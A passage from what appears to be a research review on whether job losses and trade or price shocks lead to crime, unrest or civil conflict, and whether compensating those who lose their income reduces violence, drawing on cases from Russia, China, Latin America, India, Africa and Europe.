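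Alcohol is an obvious possible cause. Homicide in Russia fell steeply in the mid-1980s during Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking and rose again after it ended, so comparing later rates with 1986 is misleading. *Vodka and violence*, a comparison of Russian regions, estimates that homicide is about 0.25 percent higher for every 1 percent more alcohol consumed. By that estimate, doubling consumption would raise homicide by only about 19 percent (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19), while the actual rate more than doubled in four years. Regional alcohol figures are poor, and heavy drinking may matter more than total consumption, so the true effect could be larger. The rest of the increase probably came from lost incomes and the collapse of policing, which happened together and are hard to separate. Estonia recovered much faster than Russia, yet its homicide rate in 1994 was nearly as high, so the depth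 of the slump isn't a sufficient explanation here either. There is a separate dispute over whether fast privatization also raised deaths from other causes.

A forecaster who looked only at political violence would conclude that Russia's economic collapse outside Chechnya was fairly peaceful.

### China's layoffs

China's state firms had guaranteed their workers a job, housing, medical care and a pension. Hurst's essay *Xiagang*, named after the Chinese term for being sent off one's post, traces how these guarantees ended. In the 1980s many firms in the northeast, a region of heavy industry, were effectively bankrupt and had quietly sent workers home. In September 1997 the party's leader, Jiang Zemin, told a party congress that firms should cut workers to become efficient and that the state should keep the large firms and let go of the small ones. By the end of 1998, at least 30 million people,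 about 15 percent of urban workers, had been laid off.

Some of the 30 million had lost their work years before Jiang's speech and were only now counted. Hurst finds that most of the new layoffs were in healthier places such as Shanghai and Nanjing, where firms had to dismiss a set share of their staff and sometimes let go of people they needed. More than 60 percent of state-sector jobs eventually disappeared. At a machine-tool plant in Hubei province, workers had to pay to keep their shares when the firm became private, and those who couldn't lost them at auction. By 2011 the plant was profitable, with 40 percent of its 1996 workforce.

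The Chinese government paid most of the people it feared might revolt. From 1998, centers attached to the firms paid laid-off workers a living allowance for up to three years. After that, the workers could claim unemployment insurance, and then a minimum income called *dibao*. Many firms offered a lump sum for each year of service in return for giving up all further claims, and others retired people early, as Poland and Hungary had. Rich cities on the coast could afford these payments, but poor cities in the northeast often paid late or not at all. The economy was also growing by about 8 percent a year, according to official figures, and many of the dismissed workers found work in private firms and street trade, usually at lower pay.

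### Protest without a movement

Laid-off Chinese workers protested often. *Chinese Workers Protest Layoffs* (2002), an article in the American left-wing newspaper Socialist Action, quotes a press report of "tens of thousands" of disputes over the layoffs and an unemployment rate of 40 percent in many northeastern cities. In February 2000, after a mine closed at Yangjiazhangzi, in Liaoning province, miners angry about their severance pay burned cars and smashed windows until troops arrived. In March 2002 tens of thousands of oil workers in Daqing protested over pensions and medical care, and workers from several factories marched together in Liaoyang.

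The authorities treated protesters and their leaders differently. In Liaoyang they paid some of the wages they owed and prosecuted a factory director for corruption, but they also sentenced two organizers, Yao Fuxin and Xiao Yunliang, to seven and four years in prison. Officials across the country usually tolerated protests by workers at a single factory over money they were owed, but moved quickly against anyone who linked several factories. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who interviewed laid-off workers in Liaoning, called the result "cellular activism", in which workers appealed to the central government's laws against local officials, one workplace at a time. Lee also noted that many had been able to buy their apartments cheaply from their employers, so even people without work had something to lose.

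The best-known protests were in the northeast, where losses had lasted longest and other jobs were scarcest, but Hurst finds that most of the new layoffs were on the coast. This suggests that the chance of finding other work mattered more than the number of dismissals, though foreign reporters may have gone to the northeast because they expected trouble there.

| Episode | Workers affected | Years | Violence | Deaths |
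|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 14 percent fewer pension contributors | 1989–96 | Strikes, occasional clashes | 1 by 1993 |
| Hungary | 25 percent fewer pension contributors | 1989–96 | Very little; a taxi drivers' blockade in 1990 | None on record by 1993 |
| Albania | About two-thirds of the population had invested in the schemes | 1997 | Armed revolt, looting | About 2,000 |
| Former Yugoslavia | Share uncertain | 1991–99 | Wars over borders, massacres | About 130,000 to 140,000 |
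| Russia, outside Chechnya | About 15 percent fewer jobs, and late or lower pay for many | 1990–98 | Homicide | About 27,000 more in 1994 than at the 1990 rate |
| China | At least 30 million, about 15 percent of urban workers | Mid-1990s to about 2005 | Road blockades, some riots | No reliable count |

### What Eastern Europe and China had in common

Several popular explanations fit only one of the two cases. Voting can't explain the lack of revolt in China, which had no competitive national elections, and growth can't explain it in Eastern Europe, which had little in the worst years. In both cases, the government still controlled its army and territory, payments reached many of the people who lost their jobs, and there was plenty of informal work. Losses also came firm by firm and on different terms, which made it harder for workers to organize together. A revolt did break out in Albania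 in 1997, where informal work and emigration were common but there was no functioning army or police.

Both cases were chosen because they stayed quiet, and some of the same features may have been present in places that turned violent. Yugoslavia's government, for example, controlled its army until 1991, and that army then fought in the wars. The features the two cases share are therefore better evidence of how a state can get through mass job losses than of how likely it is to do so.

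### What the Chinese figures leave out

The lack of revolt in China is also harder to verify than in Poland. The official count of laid-off workers included only people who had held a permanent state job since before 1986, had lost it because the firm was in trouble, still had formal ties to the firm and had found no other work. It left out people who had taken a lump sum and cut their ties. The registered urban unemployment rate, a separate figure, stayed near 3 percent, while Chinese scholars put the true rate at 8 or 9 percent. Solinger (2001), in *Why We Cannot Count the Unemployed?*, concludes that nobody, including the central government, knew how many state workers had lost their posts. In 2002 a minister put the number at 25 million, below the 30 million that Hurst reports for the end of 1998.

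Government archives from the 1990s hold some better unemployment records. Xu and Xu (2024), in *Business Environment after SOE Reforms*, used these records and found that cities with more unemployment from the reforms had fewer foreign firms after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The damage to those cities therefore lasted well beyond the layoffs.

China has no comparable archive of protests open to researchers. The police reported about 8,700 "mass incidents" in 1993 and 87,000 public-order disturbances in 2005, then stopped publishing a yearly total. Those figures combine protests over layoffs with disputes over land seizures, unpaid wages and other issues. Their definitions also changed, and they don't include deaths. Some killings became public only because they could not be hidden, as in 2009, when steelworkers in Tonghua beat to death a manager whom a private buyer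 had sent to take over their plant. A data set built from foreign newspapers would show almost no violence from China's layoffs, so it would give only a minimum for a base rate.

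## Do trade and price shocks lead to crime, rebellion or votes?

Trade and price shocks are smaller than China's layoffs or Eastern Europe's economic losses, but economists can measure their effects better by comparing places that make the affected product with others in the same country. China's records are too patchy to show what its layoffs led to, and in Eastern Europe almost everyone lost at once. The places hit hard by trade and price shocks had more killings in Brazil and Mexico, more theft and violent crime in India, more strikes in China, and more overdose deaths and votes for politicians far from the center in the United States. Researchers still disagree about whether such shocks also start civil wars.

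### Brazil after the tariff cuts

Brazil had protected its industries with high trade barriers for most of a century. Between 1990 and 1995 the government cut the average tariff from 30.5 to 12.8 percent, then left it almost unchanged. The tariff on clothing fell from 51.1 to 19.8 percent while the tariff on farm goods rose slightly, so a region full of clothing factories lost far more protection than a farming region. The biggest cuts came where tariffs had been highest, and the pattern of high and low tariffs dated from 1957, so local politicians in the 1990s had little influence over which regions lost most.

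Dix-Carneiro, Soares and Ulyssea (2017), in *Economic Shocks and Crime*, compared 411 Brazilian regions by how far tariffs had fallen on the goods they made. Between 1991 and 2000, the homicide rate in a region with larger tariff cuts than 90 percent of the others rose by 46 percent relative to a region with smaller cuts than 90 percent of the others. The average region had about 14 homicides per 100,000 people in 1991, so a 46 percent rise means six or seven more per 100,000 each year.

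The gap opened in 1995, lasted about eight years and then faded. There was no sign of it between 1980 and 1991, which makes it unlikely that the harder-hit regions were already becoming more violent.

The estimate of 46 percent comes from comparing regions within the same state. Without that restriction it falls to about 28 percent, and by 2010 homicide had risen less in the regions with the deepest cuts than elsewhere. Dix-Carneiro and colleagues think the states with the deepest cuts also changed in other ways that reduced crime. This is plausible, because Brazilian states run their own police, and homicide fell steeply after 2000 in São Paulo, the most industrial state. But it means the 46 percent is a poor guide to which parts of Brazil became more dangerous.

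Lost work was only one of the changes in these regions. Factories closed, tax revenue fell, inequality grew, more teenagers were out of school, and there were fewer police and security guards than there would otherwise have been. Dix-Carneiro and colleagues used timing to separate these possible causes. Employment fell in the 1990s and had partly recovered by 2010, while homicide rose and then fell over the same period. Public services and inequality were still getting worse in 2010, so if they had caused most of the killing, homicide should have stayed high.

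From this they calculate that the labor market accounts for 75 to 93 percent of the rise. This range assumes that each condition can affect crime only in the expected direction and that a given loss of jobs has the same effect in 2010 as in 2000. By the same estimates, if the share of people with jobs fell from 60 to 56 percent over ten years, homicide would rise by 37 to 48 percent. The recovery in employment came entirely from informal work, such as street trade and jobs without a contract. Even that work seems to have kept people out of crime, as it may have in Eastern Europe and China.

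Dix-Carneiro and colleagues used murder to measure what people do when they lose their income because Brazil has no other crime figures that are comparable across regions and years. They cite fieldwork suggesting that at least 40 percent of murders in Brazilian cities arise from robbery, the drug trade and similar crimes. In the two large states with better police records, murder and robbery also rose and fell together.

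### Mexican factories and cocaine routes

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described crime as a choice between two ways of earning a living, which is the simplest form of the opportunity-cost explanation. Suppose a legal job pays 100 a week and smuggling pays 150, but a smuggler has a one-in-five chance of getting caught and losing 300. Smuggling is then worth 150 − 0.2 × 300 = 90 on average, which is less than the job. Smuggling becomes the better choice if the legal wage falls to 80, or if the wage stays at 100 and smuggling starts to pay 170, and Mexico has had shocks of both kinds.

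Legal work in Mexico fell because Chinese factories competed with Mexican ones for American customers. Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima (2018), in *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico*, compared 520 urban municipalities between 2007 and 2010. They predicted each municipality's job losses from the share of its workers in industries where China already sold the most to the United States. Municipalities that lost one standard deviation more factory jobs, equal to about 5 percent of their nonfarm workforce, saw the annual rate of drug-related homicides rise by 5.4 more per 100,000 people. The average increase over the period was 15 per 100,000.

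The margin of error around 5.4 runs from slightly below zero to about 12, so this result is weak by itself, but results from other periods support it. Between 1998 and 2003, when Mexican homicide was falling and Chinese competition hurt a largely different set of towns, a loss of one standard deviation added about one killing per 100,000, with a much smaller margin of error. From 1998 to 2013, a loss of one standard deviation added 12 per 100,000.

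The effect also depended on whether drug traffickers were there to hire people. In the 144 municipalities with no drug trade at the start, job losses had no effect on killings. In places with a major trafficking organization, they led to an estimated 30 more drug homicides per 100,000. That number is unreliable, with a margin of error from about 3 to 58, because the predicted competition from China explains job losses less well in this smaller group. The contrast between the two groups is more informative. Dell and colleagues argue that factory closures make lookouts cheaper to hire, which makes local trafficking routes more profitable, so rival groups fight over them. Lookouts, who watch for police and rivals, are the largest group of trafficking employees, and they have to know the area, so traffickers can't easily bring them in from elsewhere. Cocaine seizures rose in the same places,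 and killings rose most where the lost jobs had probably belonged to young men with little schooling.

Dell and colleagues estimate that if Chinese exports to the United States had not changed, the increase in drug homicides, from about 6,000 in 2007 to over 20,000 in 2010, would have been 27 percent smaller, with nearly 4,000 fewer killings in 2010. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between towns because it assumes that Chinese competition had no effect on violence in towns without exposed industries. By this estimate, most of the increase had other causes, including the crackdown on traffickers that President Felipe Calderón began in December 2006.

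Smuggling began to pay more when the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in January 1994. The number of loaded trucks crossing into the United States rose from 1.9 million in 1993 to 3.5 million in 1996, and border officers inspected a smaller share of them, so cocaine was easier to hide. Hidalgo, Hornung and Selaya (2025), in *NAFTA and drug-related violence in Mexico*, studied how this affected the places the drugs passed through. They had no map of smuggling routes, so they predicted them by calculating the shortest road to the nearest of 22 border crossings from each of 76 municipalities where the authorities had destroyed large drug crops or seized cocaine before 1994. They then compared homicides of men aged 15 to 39 in municipalities on and off these routes between 1990 and 1999, because Mexico did not count drug killings separately in those years.

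After 1994 such homicides rose by 2.1 per 100,000 people in municipalities on a route, relative to other municipalities, or 26 percent of the earlier average. They rose on routes to busy border crossings but not on routes to quiet ones, as one would expect if the drugs traveled with legal cargo. Killings of women and older people did not rise on the routes.

NAFTA also destroyed work, especially for maize farmers, who had to compete with American imports. Hidalgo and colleagues tested whether this could explain their result by accounting for local tariff cuts, maize prices and the number of small maize farms, and the effect of the routes remained. Killings did not increase along imaginary routes drawn from maize regions to the border. Lost work still seems to have mattered elsewhere, because violence rose more in farming areas when Mexico removed its farm tariffs and less in manufacturing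 areas when the United States removed its own tariffs.

Mexico's national homicide rate rose only briefly, from 15.6 per 100,000 in 1993 to 17.7 in 1994, and fell to 12.5 by 1999. The title of idw's press release on the study, *Drug-related homicides increased in Mexico after NAFTA* (2026), could suggest a national increase, but Hidalgo and colleagues found that killings rose close to the routes and fell farther away. They conclude that NAFTA may have moved violence rather than added to it, especially in the long run.

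### Theft without much killing

India cut its average tariff from 80 percent in 1990 to 37 percent in 1996, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund after a payments crisis. *Poverty and Crime* (Iyer and Topalova, 2014) tracks crime in the districts of 16 states from 1988 to 1997. Where a district's average tariff fell by one standard deviation more than in other districts, people consumed about 3 percent less. Violent crime was 2.7 percent higher, property crime 3.1 percent higher, and fraud and similar offenses 6.1 percent higher. The tariff cuts had no clear effect on riots and arson, or on murder counted separately.

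These effects are much smaller than Brazil's, even on the same scale. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is usually about two and a half standard deviations, which would make the Indian effect on violent crime about 7 percent, compared with 46 percent for homicide in Brazil. The Indian figures come from police records, which miss unreported crimes. Iyer and Topalova point out that if poorer people report fewer crimes, the true effect would be larger.

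Colombia opened its markets to American farm goods in 2012, and its imports of American corn grew about twentyfold in five years. *Falling Trade Barriers and Rising Crime?* (Marcillo, Mullally and colleagues) compared 887 municipalities and found that stronger import competition raised home burglaries by 16 percent and robberies of people by 6 percent. Robberies of businesses fell by 13 percent, perhaps because some businesses had closed. Farmers also protested in large numbers. Homicide did not clearly rise, although Colombia was one of the most violent countries in the world.

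Marcillo and colleagues attribute this to the political situation. The Colombian government was negotiating with the FARC, the largest guerrilla army, and deaths in the armed conflict were falling. In Mexico, by contrast, the government was attacking the trafficking groups when the factories lost their orders. Burglary also rose less in regions that grew coca, where people could earn a living from the drug trade and depended less on legal crops.

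### Strikes in China, votes in the United States

Chinese workers faced their own export shock a few years later. China's exports had grown by about 18 percent a year from 1992 to 2008, but its manufactured exports grew by only 3.6 percent a year between 2013 and 2015. In *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown*, Campante, Chor and Li (2019) matched the slowdown in each prefecture, the level of government below the province, with strikes recorded by China Labour Bulletin, a labor rights monitor. A prefecture whose exports slowed by one standard deviation more had 0.27 more strikes a year per million workers. That is more than a quarter of the median rate of 0.96, but in a prefecture with two million workers it means about one more strike every two years.

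Most of the additional strikes were in manufacturing and over unpaid wages. In 2015, several hundred clothing workers in Dongguan, a factory city in southern China, marched peacefully after their factory shut overnight and its manager disappeared.

In the year after a bad export shock, Chinese local leaders wrote more about "maintaining social stability" in their annual reports, and their governments spent more on both security and social programs. The central government was more likely to replace a local party secretary if the prefecture had more strikes than its loss of exports would predict. Campante and colleagues take this as evidence that Beijing judges local officials on how they handle unrest, and makes allowance for economic shocks they can't control. The study's strike counts depend on news that got past the censors, so they probably miss many small disputes.

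Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local shops. That was less than 2 percent of all jobs, but the losses were heavy in towns that made furniture, clothing or electronics. The national homicide rate fell from 5.5 per 100,000 in 2000 to about 4.5 in 2014, though it might have fallen further without the trade shock. Two studies that Marcillo and colleagues cite found more property crime in the towns that faced the most competition.

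Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020), found that suicides, drug overdoses and related deaths rose in the US counties most exposed to Chinese imports, mainly among white people and especially white men. Dix-Carneiro and colleagues found no such increase in suicide in Brazil. Hardship that led to murder in Brazil may sometimes have led to addiction in the United States, where painkillers and heroin were easy to get.

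Votes changed too. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* describes a shift in exposed regions toward the right wing of the Republican Party, often at the expense of moderate Democrats, and similar gains for nationalist parties in Europe. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), found that exposed congressional districts with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while exposed majority-minority districts became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. The same economists calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast, the Democrats would have won several close states in 2016, including Michigan and Wisconsin. A small change in votes would have been enough to flip those states, so this doesn't show that most people who lost work changed parties.

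### Rain, coffee and civil war

The best-known evidence that a loss of income leads to rebellion comes from a study of rainfall and conflict in Africa. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used changes in rainfall to predict economic growth in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. They found that a five-percentage-point fall in growth made a conflict with at least 25 deaths about 50% more likely the following year.

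Antonio Ciccone challenged this in 2011. Miguel and his coauthors had measured rain by its change from one year to the next. That change is negative in a drought, but also when a normal year follows an unusually wet one. If drought caused conflict, conflicts should follow dry years, but Ciccone found that they came two years after very wet ones. When he added more recent data, he found no relationship between rain and conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied that the original result still held for the original years, and that rain had become a poor predictor of African growth after 2000. If so, the later data are not evidence for or against the theory.

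The Indian data give a separate reason to doubt that rain can stand in for income. Iyer and Topalova found that more rain reduced crime in much the same way as tariff protection did, which suggests that both worked through income. But property crime rose in very wet years as well as very dry ones, even though wet years were good for incomes. Rain must therefore also have affected crime in some other way.

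World prices are a cleaner test than rain. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, measures how price changes in Colombia's two largest exports, coffee and oil, affected violence during the country's civil war. Coffee takes a lot of labor to pick, so when its price fell by about two-thirds between 1997 and 2003, wages dropped in the coffee districts. Guerrilla attacks in the average coffee district rose by 18 percent, paramilitary attacks by 31 percent and casualties by 14 percent, relative to districts without coffee. Oil takes few workers but brings in a lot of money. When its price rose, paramilitary attacks increased in the oil districts, where there was now more local government money for paramilitaries to steal.

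Blair and colleagues found the same contrast when they pooled studies from many countries. Higher prices for oil, and for gold and diamonds that people dig by hand, increased fighting where those goods were produced, while higher farm prices did not. They calculate that when coffee prices nearly tripled in the mid-1990s, attacks in the coffee districts of Peru and Colombia fell by 55 percent. But in one study they reviewed, higher banana prices led to more fighting, though only where bananas grew on large plantations, which employ fewer people per ton and have more for armed groups to extort. Averaged over all goods, price changes had no effect on fighting.

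These results are mostly about fighting in places that already had armed groups. Studies disagree on whether price shocks also start new wars. Bazzi and Blattman found no such effect, though they did find weak signs that rising prices make existing wars shorter and less deadly. Ciccone used their data but held each country's mix of exports fixed, and did find an effect. It was largest in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2007, where a rise of one standard deviation in farm prices over three years cut the yearly risk of civil war by about 1.6 percentage points, from 2.6 percent.

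Most of Ciccone's estimates are only borderline statistically significant. A simpler version that tracks only each country's main farm export shows no significant effect for the whole period from 1957 to 2007. Falling farm prices probably raise the risk of civil war in poor countries that depend on them, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that falling prices intensify wars already in progress.

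| Episode | Workers affected | Years | Violence | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's tariff cuts | Share uncertain; most in regions that made protected goods | Cuts 1990–95, effect until about 2003 | Homicide | Six or seven more a year per 100,000 people in a hard-hit region by 2000 |
| Mexico, Chinese competition | Factory jobs equal to about 5 percent of nonfarm workers in a hard-hit town | 2007–10 | Drug killings | About 5 more a year per 100,000 in such a town |
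| Mexico, NAFTA smuggling routes | Not a loss of work | 1994–99 | Fights between trafficking groups | About 2 more a year per 100,000 on the routes |
| India's tariff cuts | Share uncertain | 1991–97 | Theft, fraud, violent crime | No clear effect on murder |
| Colombian coffee | Coffee growers and pickers; share uncertain | 1997–2003 | Guerrilla and paramilitary attacks | 14 percent more casualties in coffee districts |
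| China's export slowdown | Export workers; share uncertain | 2013–15 | Strikes | No reliable count |
| United States, Chinese competition | 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs, under 2 percent | 1999–2011 | Some property crime | More suicides and overdoses |

### Why the same loss leads to murder, insurgency or a protest vote

Losing a job lowers the opportunity cost of crime and rebellion. Voting takes an hour at most, so losing a job hardly changes what people give up to do it. Opportunity cost therefore can't explain protest votes, which make more sense as an expression of grievance. It better explains killings and robberies, but leaves out who is offering the criminal work.

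An unemployed man can steal by himself, but he can join a trafficking group or a guerrilla army only if there is one nearby. This best explains the difference between Mexican towns with and without drug traffickers, and it fits two economic shocks in Colombia. When coffee prices collapsed in the late 1990s, guerrillas and paramilitaries were at war and needed men. When corn growers lost their market after 2012, the largest guerrilla army was negotiating to disband, and the shock led to burglary and mass protest. The two shocks differed in size and hit different farmers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

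A price change can also hurt one group while it helps another. McGuirk and Burke (2017), in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, separated battles over territory from violence over food and other goods, such as looting. In farming areas, higher food prices reduced battles over territory, because farmers had more to gain from farming than from fighting. But higher prices increased looting, because people who bought their food were poorer and farmers' stores were worth more. In areas without crops, higher food prices increased both kinds of violence.

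Age probably also matters. More than 95 percent of the victims of Mexican drug killings were men, and about half were under 30. Older workers commit far fewer crimes than young men and vote more often, so a shock to a long-established factory workforce is more likely to affect elections. Age could explain part of the difference between the United States and Mexico, but none of these studies tests this directly.

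Crime rose in Brazil, India, Mexico and Colombia even though all four held elections in those years, so voting does not simply take the place of crime. In Brazil, the same tariff cuts that raised homicide also reduced the vote for left-wing presidential candidates, according to Pedro Ogeda, Emanuel Ornelas and Rodrigo Soares, who think the cuts had weakened the unions that brought out that vote. In Mexico, Dell and colleagues found that job losses made people less satisfied with their politicians but had no effect on whether the mayor's party lost office. The people who changed how they voted were probably not the ones who took up crime.

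Much of the apparent difference between countries may also come from what researchers counted. The Brazilian crime study measures murders, the Chinese one measures strikes, and most of the American ones measure votes or deaths from other causes. Strikes may well have risen in Brazil too, and murders in China. Only a study that measured all of these outcomes in the same regions after the same shock could show how people's responses are split among them.

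The same proportional rise in risk also adds far more violence where the risk is already high. Suppose a shock raised the yearly risk of civil war by half everywhere for twenty years. In 45 African countries, each with a yearly risk of 2.6 percent, the expected number of new wars would rise from about 23 to 35. In 20 Western countries, each with a yearly risk of 0.2 percent, it would rise from 0.8 to 1.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

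## Does compensating the losers prevent violence?

If losing income makes violence more likely, replacing that income should reduce the risk. Compensation means money, services or jobs for people who lose from an economic change. Its effect on violence is hard to measure because governments tend to give the most support where they expect trouble. If a government sends relief to ten restless towns and none to ten calm ones, the restless towns may still have more riots, even if the relief prevented half the riots they would otherwise have had. Researchers therefore look for cases in which support rose or fell for some other reason, such as an eligibility rule or a decision about the national debt.

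### When governments cut spending

European governments have often cut support, and Ponticelli and Voth measured the unrest that accompanied those cuts between 1919 and 2008. In years when central government spending rose, countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents of unrest, and small cuts made no difference. The average was 2.7 in years with cuts of more than 3 percent of GDP, and about 4 with cuts of 5 percent or more. Tax increases had little effect on unrest.

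These averages probably exaggerate the effect of the cuts, because some of the largest cuts came in exceptional years. Poland made the largest in 1982, under martial law, and Finland the second-largest in 1947, soon after a war. When Ponticelli and Voth compare each country with itself over time and allow for growth, population and political system, a cut of 5 percent of GDP adds about 0.33 incidents per 10 million people to an average of 0.72. That is an increase of about 45 percent, whereas the raw averages nearly triple. Most of the additional incidents were demonstrations, riots and strikes. Government spending also pays for soldiers and roads, so spending cuts are only a rough measure of lost support for the people who need it.

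A recession could cause both the cuts and the unrest. To test for this, Ponticelli and Voth's working paper used International Monetary Fund records of 173 budget adjustments that governments made out of concern about long-term debt. Spending cuts made for this reason were still associated with more unrest, and unexpected cuts had the strongest effect.

Their 2020 article uses a different check, based on the tendency of governments to copy their neighbors. When neighboring countries raised spending by one percent of GDP, a country raised its own by about half a percent the next year. A cut in France might therefore lead to one in Belgium, regardless of the public mood there. By this method, a cut of 2.5 percent of GDP adds 1.7 incidents per 10 million people, ten times the 0.16 from the simple comparison. Ponticelli and Voth explain the gap by arguing that politicians avoid cuts when they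 expect unrest, which would hide part of the effect. But a tenfold difference is suspicious, because neighboring countries often have slumps together, and their growth figures may not capture everything they share. The checks make it likely that cuts cause unrest, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The two versions differ on the role of political systems. The working paper finds broadly similar responses in democracies and autocracies, and a weaker response where courts and legislatures tightly constrain the government. The article finds the link only in full democracies. But it has 904 country-years for full democracies and 267 for all other countries, and its estimate for the others is so imprecise that the effect there could be zero or as large as in full democracies.

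Starting a payment may also calm people less than stopping one angers them. In the working paper, spending increases had no clear effect on unrest. Governments that faced unrest after cutting spending reversed course more sharply, going from cuts of more than 2 percent of GDP to increases of over 0.75 percent the next year. This is one reason generous spending and unrest can appear together.

People often protested before they had lost any money. Italians protested against a plan to cut pensions and benefits mostly in October and November 1994, although the cuts were for the 1995 budget. Strikes spread across France in late 1995, right after Prime Minister Alain Juppé presented his austerity plan to parliament. A sense of injustice can explain protests against cuts that have not yet happened, but hardship can't. Austerity also has political effects short of violence. *Does Austerity Cause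 Polarization?* (Huebscher, Sattler and Wagner, 2020) found that it increased polarization in Western democracies.

### Unemployment insurance in Brazil

The best evidence on whether unemployment insurance prevents crime comes from *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022), which matched men's job records with criminal court cases from 2009 to 2017. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were 23 percent more likely to be prosecuted in the following year than similar men who kept theirs, and the gap was still there four years later. Young men and men who had not held the job for long accounted for the whole increase.

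Dismissed workers could draw about 80 percent of their pay for three to five months, but only if at least 16 months had passed since the last layoff for which they had claimed benefits. Britto and colleagues compared men who had just passed that limit with otherwise similar men who had just missed it. In the six months after the layoff, about 29 of every 10,000 men who qualified were prosecuted, compared with about 37 of every 10,000 who had just missed the limit, a reduction of 21 percent. Not everyone who qualified claimed benefits. For those who did, the estimated reduction is 37 percent, enough to cancel the increase in prosecutions that comes with losing a job.

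The evidence for this reduction is weaker than the evidence that layoffs raise crime. If benefits had no effect, a gap as large as 21 percent would appear by chance about one time in twelve. The reduction was clearer among men under 30, at 30 percent, and older men showed no clear effect. By these figures, the government had to make about 1,300 men eligible, at a cost of roughly 2.7 million reais, to prevent one prosecution. The benefits also supported families and may have prevented crimes that never reached a court.

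The protection ended when the payments stopped. Among men who had used up their five months of benefits, arrests in the act of committing a crime rose by 36 percent relative to similar men who still had jobs. Prosecutions over three years were slightly lower for the men who had qualified for benefits, which suggests that the benefits didn't merely postpone crime, but the difference is too small and uncertain to prove it. Britto and colleagues also cite a Danish study that found no effect of benefits on crime, and they think the results may differ because Denmark has higher incomes and less crime.

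### Poor relief and cash

England had a much earlier form of insurance, the parish relief provided under the Old Poor Law from 1601 to 1834. From 1795, magistrates in many southern counties tied payments to the price of bread and the size of the family, so relief rose after a bad harvest. Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun compared English counties from the mid-seventeenth century to the early nineteenth and found that those with more generous relief had less unrest, which mainly took the form of food riots. Parishes may also have raised relief after riots, which would make the effect of relief on unrest look smaller than it was.

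Poor relief didn't prevent the Swing riots, and some of the rioters' complaints were about relief itself. At Brede, in Sussex, in November 1830, laborers put the official who ran poor relief into the cart he had made paupers pull, and wheeled him out of the parish. Parliament then cut relief sharply in 1834 and tried to make applicants enter workhouses. Eric Melander and Martina Miotto compared counties before and after the reform and found that crime rose more where relief fell more, especially in months when farms had little work. The increase was in theft and other nonviolent property crime.

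American relief in the 1930s also seems to have reduced property crime. Price Fishback, Ryan Johnson and Shawn Kantor followed 81 large cities from 1930 to 1940 and estimated that 10 percent more relief spending reduced it by about 1.5 percent. If the same relationship held for larger changes, doubling relief would have reduced it by about 10 percent. They suggest that work relief may have reduced crime more than cash relief did, because it left people less free time.

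Regular cash payments to everyone have had mixed effects on crime. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and a study cited by Britto and colleagues found that the payment reduced property crime by 10 percent but increased drug and alcohol incidents by 8 percent. A very small payment can reduce crime if it comes at the right moment. In Uruguay, raising prisoners' release payment from 30 to 100 pesos eliminated new offenses on their first day out.

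Single payments often have only short-lived effects. In a trial with 999 young men in Monrovia, Liberia, many of whom lived by theft or drug dealing, Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan gave $200 to one group, a course of therapy to another, both to a third and neither to a fourth. After a year, the men given only money were committing about as much crime as those given nothing, but crime stayed lower among those given money after therapy.

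### Guaranteed work in India

India's job guarantee is the largest test of whether public work reduces violence. A 2005 law gave every rural household, about 70 percent of the population, the right to 100 days of manual work a year at the minimum wage. The program started in 200 of the poorest districts in February 2006 and reached all rural districts by April 2008. Many of the poorest districts were also strongholds of the Naxalites, Maoist rebels who had fought the state since 1967, and the government hoped the jobs would weaken them.

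The guarantee works partly as insurance, because people can ask for the work when the harvest fails. Fetzer estimates in *Non-Technical Summary* that a monsoon with 10 percent less rain reduces farm output by about 4.5 percent and raises participation in the program by about 4.6 percent. Before the program, violence rose after poor monsoons. Afterward, farm wages no longer fell in bad years, and the link between rain and violence disappeared. This is stronger evidence than most rainfall studies offer, because he could show the effect on wages as well as on violence. People who never used the program also benefited from steadier wages. The guarantee may have reduced violence at home too. *Domestic violence and workfare* reports that it reduced the effect of bad rainfall on recorded domestic violence by 8 to 22 percent.

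But the conflict became more violent when the program started. In *Guns and butter?*, Khanna and Zimmermann compared districts just poor enough to join the first group with districts that just missed it, and estimated that the program led to about 914 more deaths in 368 more incidents over the following year. Those numbers are probably too high, since official figures put all deaths in the Maoist conflict below 1,000 in 2006, but the finding that violence rose is more believable.

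The police started most of the additional attacks, and the people killed were mostly rebels. Khanna and Zimmermann think the promise of jobs made villagers more willing to tell the police where the rebels were. Rebels then attacked more civilians, some of whom they accused of informing. The jobs probably weren't drawing men away from the rebels yet, because in its early years the program turned away many applicants and officials stole part of the wages. Khanna and Zimmermann can't rule out that both sides fought harder for districts that would soon receive money. But in that case rebels would probably have attacked the police more, and police deaths barely rose.

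These two results are compatible if the program raised violence at first and lowered it later. Sustainable Security's *Development for Peace* (2017) describes this pattern, in which better-informed police fight more at first and then win. Khanna and Zimmermann also cite a study in which the long-run fall in violence was concentrated in Andhra Pradesh, which ran the program well. But its police were also unusually effective against the Maoists, so the jobs may not explain the whole fall.

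### Training former fighters

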